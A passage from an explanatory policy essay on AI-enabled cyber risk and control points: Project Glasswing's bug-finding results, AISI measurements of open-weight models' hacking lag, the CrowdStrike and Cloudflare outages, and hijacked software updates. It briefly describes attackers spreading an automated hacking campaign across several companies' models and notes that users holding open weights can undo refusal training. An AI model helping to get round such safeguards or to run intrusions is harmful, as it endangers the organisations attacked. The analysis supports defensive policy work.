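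A more recent campaign used several companies' models. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an October 2026 report by The Information about a largely automated hacking campaign against 400 Latin American financial firms. The hackers used models from Anthropic, from Moonshot, which is based in China, and from SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's company. Each company could see and ban only its own share of the activity. A ban from Moonshot's own service also achieves less, because the company publishes the parameters of some of its models and banned users can run those elsewhere.

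### Project Glasswing: defenders first

A host can also give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software. Launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

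Anthropic says that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

Patching went much more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and the model found 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious flaws. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't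 write patches fast enough.

Part of the shortfall in May was simply that the reports were recent. But the share hadn't improved by November, when the total included less serious flaws and findings from other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count, which on 2 November stood at:

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
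| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 13% of what its models had found, and maintainers had fixed 12% of what it reported. If all 629 fixes came after the April launch, maintainers fixed about three a day, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 reports would take four years. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without an advisory, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check may be false alarms. The count also doesn't show whether owners have installed the fixes.

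Waiting to report a flaw also gives other people time to find it. The security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws, some of them may be attackers.

Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. The backlog of unfixed flaws also supports Cloudflare's case for filters and isolation.

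### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic widened access in stages, so different defenders got different head starts.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Days since launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 partners | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5, with high-risk requests blocked | 63 |
| 21 August | Business customers, through Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested fixes | 136 |
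| 6 October | Security teams that apply and pass vetting, in three tiers | 182 |

Anthropic never made the strongest version public, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that in late November the company still offered its newest Mythos model only to vetted organisations.

Other companies' models ended Anthropic's lead sooner than its own releases did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI dates both models' jump in ability to April. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulation. Defenders no longer had exclusive access to this ability, but the developers remained a control point because they could still restrict or withdraw their models.

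The first group of partners left out many defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented until the June expansion. Anthropic chose the second group for its reach, and estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The members come from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number.

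Confidentiality widened the gap at first. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the original agreements stopped partners from publishing what they found. Anthropic dropped that restriction in May, so organisations outside the programme could then learn from the partners' results.

### The case for giving the biggest suppliers priority

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, which means deciding who gets a powerful AI capability in a way that favours defenders. Withholding a model from everybody doesn't keep the capability from determined attackers, who may steal a model, build one, or use an open-weight model that is slightly behind. Attackers may then get the capability before defenders do.

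How widely to share a capability depends on its risk. A developer can promote a low-risk tool to all defenders, use identity checks to manage access to a riskier one, and by default refuse the most dangerous capabilities to all but a few vetted organisations. An AI company can vet only a limited number of organisations, so priority goes to those whose work also protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. For example, vetting 200 hospital groups that each serve 500,000 people (invented figures) would cover 100 million people. A single partner that meets Anthropic's criterion reaches that many, and a maker of browsers or phones can reach billions.

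This is the same logic as filtering at 20 large internet providers instead of thousands of customer networks. This approach works best where the supplier can also install the fix, as Google mostly can with Chrome. It works less well for a hospital whose main weakness is an old server or a stolen password. Most breaches in Verizon's data didn't begin with an exploited flaw, and better code from large suppliers would prevent few of those breaches.

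Small defenders can be given a model's results without access to the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. Security products can instead run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert. A hospital that already pays for such a product could then benefit without hiring anyone who knows how to use the model. The approach is weaker when the output describes a flaw in widely used code, since that helps attackers too. Anthropic designed Claude Security to scan code that the customer owns, so its safety partly depends on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

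Some researchers doubt that the restrictions protected much. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had showcased. These results weaken the claim that only Mythos could understand those flaws. They are poorer evidence that small models can find new ones, because explaining a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code.

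### What developers give up by publishing the weights

Publishing a model's parameters, also called its weights, lets users run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and keep using it even if the developer stops supporting it. It also lets researchers study the model's internals.

A developer who releases a model's weights loses nearly all of the controls a host has. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access, and that releasing the weights gives these up permanently. Training the model to refuse requests still has some effect at first, but users who have the weights can often reverse it. The developer also can't recall the copies. The chokepoint then covers only requests sent to the developer's own service, which an attacker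 can avoid.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI measured how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It paired each open model with a closed model of similar ability and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

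The four-month figure is more reliable because it comes from a much larger set of short tasks, while the other comes from only a few simulated networks. Both figures may be slightly too long because AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

Other estimates of the lag differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average on an index of general ability. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the open model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's estimate is the most relevant to attacks on software.

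Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far into the network, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets may prefer a cheap model that sometimes works.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

Government tests had found no match for Mythos Preview by August. That month, AISI and CAISI updated their joint test of Kimi K3, a model Moonshot had planned to publish in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts and completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, that model took over the network in three of ten attempts and averaged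 22 steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version took over the network in six of ten.

The difference between one success in ten and three in ten could be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed once or not at all in about 15% of such tests. The second part of the assessment provides clearer evidence. It tested whether models could write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most capable models reached the final stage, running their own code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

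The later GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, repeats his earlier claim that it crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He writes about open models for a living but says he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He also describes a test by Epoch AI, in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious attack, but the test doesn't show how often the model succeeds or how it compares with Mythos Preview on the same tasks.

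Evidence from October, however, suggests that open models lag behind the best closed ones. Attackers and defenders were both working on PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other websites. An exploit built for one server rarely works on another because it has to fit the exact configuration. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security firm Hacktron, reports that the best closed models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed to do so. So no public test has shown an open model matching Mythos Preview on all tasks, but the gap may already have closed on some.

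If Lambert is right, the lag was about five months. A few weeks before 30 October, he wrote that the weights had been public for over a month, which implies a release around early September. That lag would fall within AISI's range, although the institute had warned that its results couldn't be used to predict when open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

### The lag as time to prepare

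In the April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an adaptation buffer. She argued that trying to stop a capability from spreading is unlikely to work for long, because the cost of building a model at a given level falls quickly. In her view, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available is still useful if governments and companies spend it strengthening other defenses. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models.

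The cases of software patches, email rules, DNA screening and vaccines give an idea of how much can happen in four to seven months.

| Defense | Time it took | Ready after four months? | Ready after seven months? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's rule against React2Shell | 3 days from the report | Yes | Yes |
| Critical Chrome fixes, from report to release | Median 22 days, longest 83 | Yes | Yes |
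| Gmail's rules for bulk senders, from announcement to enforcement | About 6 months | No | Yes |
| Owners patching known exploited flaws | 9% still open after a year | 79–87% closed | 87–91% closed |
| Android fixes reaching Pixel phones | Median 181 days | Fewer than half | More than half |
| First update of DNA screening software for AI-designed proteins | 10 months | No | No |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to first authorisation | 326 days | No | No |
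| US phone companies signing calls | 55% of calls after five years | No | No |

Chokepoint defenses in software fit comfortably into the buffer, as does most patching. The software rows are optimistic, however, because those defenders already knew which flaw to fix. With a new AI capability, defenders first have to find the flaws, and Glasswing's backlog shows that writing the fixes can take most of the available time. In the case of PHP2Shell, researchers using new models found a way to exploit the flaw in August, but PHP's developers didn't release a fix until 21 October, four days after Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the process slow and manual and said it wouldn't cope with the number of exploits he expected.

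The buffer is also shorter for defenders who get access late:

usable buffer = date an open model catches up − date the defender gets the tool.

If GLM-5.3 caught up in early September, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about five months, and the power companies and hospitals that joined on 2 June had about three. Security teams that could first apply in October had none, although they could have used weaker public models in the meantime. Each month that the lag AISI estimates shrinks takes a month from everyone's head start, which can be all of it for those who join late. Theft of a closed model's weights would immediately end everyone's head start.

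### Where the time may not be enough

Critics of relying on adaptation point out that in some fields defenses arrive too late. Kevin Esvelt, whose group ran the 2023 test of DNA suppliers, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) for slowing the spread of the ability to start pandemics and for building better detection and protection. Delay matters more in biology because defenses take longer to deploy. A seven-month buffer starting in January 2020 would have run out in August, nearly four months before any Western country authorised a COVID-19 vaccine. Benchtop DNA synthesizers and poorly ventilated buildings will stay in use for years after any AI company gives a warning.

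The buffer has the best chance of working in software, but people disagree about how well it has worked even there. Lambert thinks that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in their severity. He wrote that before several critical flaws became public in one week in October. He says he still largely stands by it but is nervous. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that a leak to criminals or hostile states would be a disaster.

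The first weeks of PHP2Shell fit Lambert's view better. Attempts were widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The security firm Dream found one campaign that took full control of 24 firewalls in four countries, while the cloud security company Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. But intrusions are often discovered months later, and open models may still have been unable to adapt the exploit. The buffer will be tested when open models can adapt it for use against the servers that remain unpatched.

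AISI measured only cyber capabilities and cautions against applying the result to anything else. A developer deciding whether to publish a model that could help somebody make a pathogen therefore can't assume that defenders have four to seven months. Defenders would need longer anyway. The developer could hold back the weights until tests show that the model adds little to what people can already do, or until the relevant defenses are in place.

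## What reliance on a few control points costs: outages, hijacked updates and concentrated power

A faulty change at a control point spreads as widely as a good one, and so does a malicious one if an attacker gets into the channel that delivers changes. The largest such accident so far came from CrowdStrike, whose software helps large organisations detect intruders.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024: 78 minutes to withdraw, 11 days to repair

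CrowdStrike runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer and sends it two kinds of update. New versions of the program go out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind is a data file describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these files a day, according to TechRadar's *Perfect storm*, and sent them to every customer at once to keep up with attackers.

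The file of 19 July was supposed to catch attackers misusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file format had 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months, because every earlier file accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look there. The new file required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist. The program that checked files before release also assumed there were 21 values, so it let the file through.

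CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file could crash any Windows computer that received it in those 78 minutes and ran a sensor version released since February. Staying a version or two behind probably didn't protect many customers, since the older versions they were allowed to keep would mostly have been recent enough to be affected.

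Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines failed, or about 109,000 for each minute the file was out. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many people depend on the organisations that owned them. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), given to a House subcommittee on the company's behalf. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800, hospitals cancelled surgeries, and some emergency call centres had trouble taking calls, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The committee's chairman put the losses at $5.4 billion, or about $635 per machine, according to Healthcare IT News' *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*.

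Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those already crashing. The sensor loads early in Windows startup so that it starts before any malware, so a computer with the bad file could crash again after every restart. Some machines stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. The rest needed a manual workaround, which CrowdStrike published in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. According to GeekWire, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Many organisations encrypt their disks, so their staff also had to find a recovery key for each machine.

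CrowdStrike couldn't repair these computers through the update channel that had broken them, because a computer that keeps crashing can't download anything. Thousands of IT departments had to do the repairs, with all the delays of an endpoint defense. CrowdStrike offered automated repair methods from 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by the evening of 29 July, almost 11 days after the withdrawal. The repair therefore took about 200 times as long as the withdrawal.

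Those percentages overstate the share of crashed machines that had been repaired, because they compare all Windows sensors with the week before, including sensors that never crashed. If, hypothetically, half of the sensors had crashed, 97% online overall would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still down.

Each repair was simple, but there were millions of them. If each took 15 minutes, again an assumed figure, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, which is consistent with the "millions of manual labor hours" that PYMNTS reports. Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, had 45,000 crashed computers and switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew. At the same rate, 100 technicians working 12 hours a day would need more than nine days to fix them all.

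At the same U.S. House hearing, Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled that a faulty Symantec update had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates in increments, moved code out of the Windows kernel, and built a way for computers to recover automatically. Of these changes, automatic recovery would have helped most in 2024, because a computer that can undo a bad update doesn't need a visit from a technician.

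### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare's outages were much shorter because the faults were on its own servers. The first, on 18 November 2025, began with a change to database permissions. A database query builds a file of traits that help to tell bots from people, and Cloudflare sends a new copy to its whole network every five minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The permissions change filled the file with duplicates until it exceeded a limit of 200 traits, and the software that handles customers' traffic failed when it tried to read the file.

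Engineers took about three hours to find the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time. The staff suspected an attack, possibly by the Aisuru botnet.

Most customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare tool that had also failed. Some of Cloudflare's repair tools were behind systems that were down. Organisations that found a way around Cloudflare had to improvise, and a site that bypasses Cloudflare also loses the protection of Cloudflare's firewall. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that these organisations ask who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

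The second outage came 17 days later, on 5 December, during the React2Shell emergency. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to engineers switching off an internal testing tool, whereas press reports blamed an emergency firewall rule. The rule had already been running for three days, but it examined only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, while Next.js sites accept up to a megabyte. Cloudflare began raising the limit gradually. The testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through another system that sends settings to every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare, this triggered a bug that had been in the older version of its traffic software for years.

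The change that protected customers followed the careful procedure, but a side change that seemed harmless skipped it. Sites that ran on the older software and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules returned errors, while sites without those rules stayed up. The affected sites accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

| Faulty change | Time to reverse it | Time until service was back |
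| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | 97% of sensors after 6 days, 99% after 11 |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours | About 5½ hours for all services |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |

The table uses the timelines in Cloudflare's two reports. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) listed the length of the November outage as "approximately two hours and ten minutes", which is hard to reconcile with errors that began at 11:28 and mostly ended at 14:30, about three hours later.

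After its November outage, Cloudflare planned changes to stop a single update from taking down the whole network, but it had not finished them by 5 December. It already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically restored the old version if errors rose. Settings and data files skipped these stages. Cloudflare concluded that changing its network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

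The new system, Snapstone, bundles a change to settings or data into a package, releases it in stages, watches for errors and reverses the change automatically if they appear. By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete and that most internal changes no longer reached the whole network instantly. Servers that receive an unreadable file now keep using the old one where possible. If there is no old one, each service either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it. Letting traffic through keeps sites online, but it also lets an attacker who learns how to break a filter switch it off.

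In Cloudflare's system for running customers' code, free customers now get each change first, so they encounter most of the faults, but they also get new protections earlier. Firewall rules may still skip this staged release. In June 2026 Cloudflare said that a new rule reached its whole network in under 30 seconds, which is either too fast for a staged release or the time taken by the last stage alone.

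### How long a rollout should take

A staged rollout reduces the number of machines that a bad update reaches, but it leaves some machines unprotected for longer. A small model shows when each risk is larger. Suppose that an update reaches all machines evenly over T hours, and that

- q is the chance that the update is faulty,
- d is the number of hours the company needs to notice a fault and withdraw the update,
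- a is the chance per hour that an unprotected machine suffers a break-in which the update would have stopped,
- k is how many crashes one break-in is worth.

If T is longer than d, a faulty update reaches a share d/T of the machines, and the average machine waits T/2 hours for protection. The expected harm per machine, measured in crashes, is then

q × d/T + k × a × T/2,

while releasing the update to everybody at once costs q. The best length for the rollout is √(2qd / ka). If that comes out at less than twice d, it is better to release the update at once.

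CrowdStrike's case gives rough values for q and d. The company had sent out such files for about a decade without a comparable accident. At 11 a day, that is some 40,000 files, so q is about 1 in 40,000, and d is 1.3 hours. The table covers 8.5 million machines and two invented levels of danger, a quiet threat with a 1 in 100 million chance of a break-in per hour and an active attack with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

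| Rollout | Expected crashes per update | Expected break-ins, quiet threat | Expected break-ins, active attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 213 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 6 hours | 46 | 0.3 | 255 |
| Over 24 hours | 12 | 1 | 1,020 |
| Over 7 days | 2 | 7 | 7,140 |

If one break-in is as bad as ten crashes, the best rollout for the quiet threat takes about a day. Against the active attack, even the six-hour rollout causes about 12 times as much harm as releasing the update at once.

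A less harmful option between these extremes is to send the update to a few thousand machines, wait briefly, and then release it to everyone. If the pause catches every fault, it does more good than harm as long as it is shorter than q / ka, which is 250 hours for the quiet threat and 15 minutes for the active attack. The CrowdStrike fault would probably have appeared on the first machines within minutes, and in December Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the change that caused it. A pause of five or ten minutes would therefore have prevented most of the damage in both cases, and neither company was responding to an attack severe enough for the pause to do more harm than good.

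The model also underestimates the harm from releasing everything at once. The usual staff can repair 8.5 million machines that crash one at a time over a decade, but when they all crash on one morning, airlines and hospitals stop together and there aren't enough technicians to fix them.

React2Shell, by contrast, created pressure to deploy quickly. Unprotected addresses received about three attacks an hour in December, which left little time to test a firewall rule released after disclosure. But Cloudflare's rule was live a day before disclosure, when the chance of an attack was close to zero. Companies that run control points can test their protections in stages if they learn of a flaw before the public does, which is a strong reason to warn them early.

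CrowdStrike now sends its data files to progressively larger groups of machines and watches for problems at each step. Customers can also choose to get the files early or later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). A hospital might reasonably wait, but if every customer did, there would be no early group to find the faults.

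### When the update comes from the attacker

Staged rollouts work because a crash is obvious. An attacker who hijacks an update channel tries to avoid visible effects, so the attack can go unnoticed for months.

SolarWinds, which sells network-monitoring software, is the best-known example of a hijacked update. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence broke into the system that built the company's software and inserted a backdoor. From March 2020, SolarWinds sent customers the altered program with its own valid digital signature, and about 18,000 installed it. The security firm FireEye discovered the intrusion in December, about nine months later, so spreading the rollout over a day or a week would have protected nobody.

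The hijack of Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, was smaller and used a different method. Attackers got into the shared server that hosted the project's website, beginning in June 2025 according to Forrester's *When A Hosting Provider Becomes A Hostile Provider*. The server then redirected certain users' update requests to the attackers' machines. *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC), reports that researchers attribute the campaign to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese group. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three victims, all with interests in East Asia, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

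The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) reports that Notepad++ developer Don Ho said the break-in happened at the hosting provider and the program's code was not at fault. The break-in let the attackers redirect traffic. Computers accepted the fake updates because the program's checks on them were weak, according to TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers*, and the project has since strengthened those checks. An updater that accepts only files signed with the developer's private key would have rejected the fake ones, whoever controlled the server. The breach lasted until December, and Ho has since moved the site to another host.

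A trusted updater is an efficient route for an attacker because it is designed to install new code. Security software treats these installations as normal, and the updater often has permission to change any program on the machine. The attacker doesn't have to deceive each victim or find a flaw in each network. Owners who follow the usual advice and update promptly get the malicious version first.

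Waiting a week before installing updates helps protect users from malicious updates that others spot quickly. It would not have protected Notepad++ or SolarWinds users, because nobody discovered those hijacks within a week. Patches for flaws under attack can't wait that long, so a sensible policy has to exempt them from the delay, but a hijacker can then label a malicious update as urgent.

The damage from SolarWinds was limited mostly by the attackers' own capacity. By the US government's count, they went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6% of the 18,000 organisations that had installed the altered update. Exploring a network quietly took skilled people, so the attackers had reason to concentrate on the most valuable targets. AI agents could ease this limit. In the campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, the model did most of the work in each intrusion.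 An attacker with enough agents might break into many more of the organisations that install an altered update, although each extra intrusion also raises the chance that somebody notices.

### The objection from concentrated power

So far the harm has come from mistakes and intruders. The political objection is that an organisation running a control point can also deliberately use the power this gives it, and that governments will try to make it do so.

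Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made this case in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and updated it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants society to speed up technologies that help defenders, but prefers those that work without a central authority. One of his examples is Switzerland, which could manage without a strong central ruler because its mountains made it hard to conquer. On AI, he argued against leaving the most powerful systems to a single trusted body. He cited nine polls he had run on Twitter, and in every one a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. Polls of his own followers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but other people share the worry.

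A company that runs a control point can use it to censor. In 2017 Cloudflare stopped serving the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to do it, and said that nobody should have that power. Without Cloudflare's protection, an unpopular site can struggle to stay online during a flood of malicious traffic.

Relying on a few control points can also cut people off from something they need. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in 2010, without a court order. They could do this because of the same reach that makes payment firms useful against fraud. In June 2026, every customer of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it because of a government letter about foreign users.

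Others can also capture a trusted update channel. A foreign state did this by stealth in the SolarWinds attack. In 2016 the FBI tried to do it through the courts, seeking an order to make Apple write and sign special software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. If the FBI had won, a trusted update channel would have become a tool for getting into phones.

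The objection is much stronger against some control points than others. A firewall rule against React2Shell blocks a malformed request whoever sends it, and chlorine in a reservoir disinfects every household's water alike. These leave the operator little room for favouritism, although it can still choose whom to serve. Deciding who may buy DNA or use an AI model requires judgement about people, which the operator can get wrong or abuse.

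Systems without a control point have drawbacks too. The Aisuru botnet's operators now store their command servers' addresses on Ethereum, the blockchain Buterin co-founded, where no registrar can suspend them. Buterin favours defenses like cleaner indoor air because they protect people without anyone deciding who deserves protection, but air cleaning has to be installed one building at a time.

### What the safeguards cost in speed

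At the CrowdStrike hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, called for more diversity among vendors. If four companies each protect a quarter of sites, a fault at one affects only that quarter, and a site that one company drops has three others to try. Suppose the time each company takes to protect its sites against a new threat is random, with a median of 12 hours. On average, half of the sites have protection after 12 hours, as with a single company, but the last of the four companies typically finishes after about 32. Each company also needs an early warning, and each warning adds to the risk of a leak. Meyers countered that each new customer gives CrowdStrike more data and so improves protection for the others. Splitting customers among several companies loses some of that benefit.

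A second provider helps a site only if its owner can switch to it during an outage. Many customers couldn't log in during Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, so the switch has to work without the first provider's help.

Having an outside reviewer approve every update would slow releases. With 11 updates a day and two hours for each, the delay would be harmless for the quiet threat in the model but too long for the active attack. Auditing the release process instead adds no delay to individual updates. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code and its release procedure.

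Checking an update's signature takes a fraction of a second and would have stopped the Notepad++ attack, but not the SolarWinds attack, because the company itself signed the altered program. To detect that kind of tampering, independent parties can build the program from its source code, if it is published, and compare the results, which adds minutes or hours. Another defense is a public log of every release, which barely delays updates and makes it risky for attackers to send a special version to a few chosen victims, but it works only if somebody reads it.

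When customers can opt out of an update or postpone it, most of the delay affects those who choose it. That seems fair for a company that tests its own systems, but it is less fair when the unprotected machine can harm others, as an infected router does. Opt-outs also don't help people whom the operator refuses to serve.

Open standards keep a single firm from owning a defense, since anyone can run a mail server that supports sender authentication and any phone company can sign calls. But adoption is slow, as it has been for call signing. Sender authentication spread quickly only after Gmail enforced it, which relied on the kind of dominant provider that open standards are supposed to avoid. The new US rules for DNA orders mix central control with openness by using a single government test that is open to any developer's screening software.

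Buterin accepts that decentralised defenses may be too slow if powerful AI arrives within a few years. In the 2025 essay he first suggested legal liability for harm. As a fallback if that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two during an emergency. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed new signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so the signers couldn't shut down one country or company while sparing another.

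This chokepoint defense would need years of preparation because the chips have to be in the machines beforehand. The design prevents the signers from picking targets, which answers much of the objection. But it also means they couldn't stop a single criminal group or one stolen model without stopping everybody else, so they would probably hesitate to use the switch at all.
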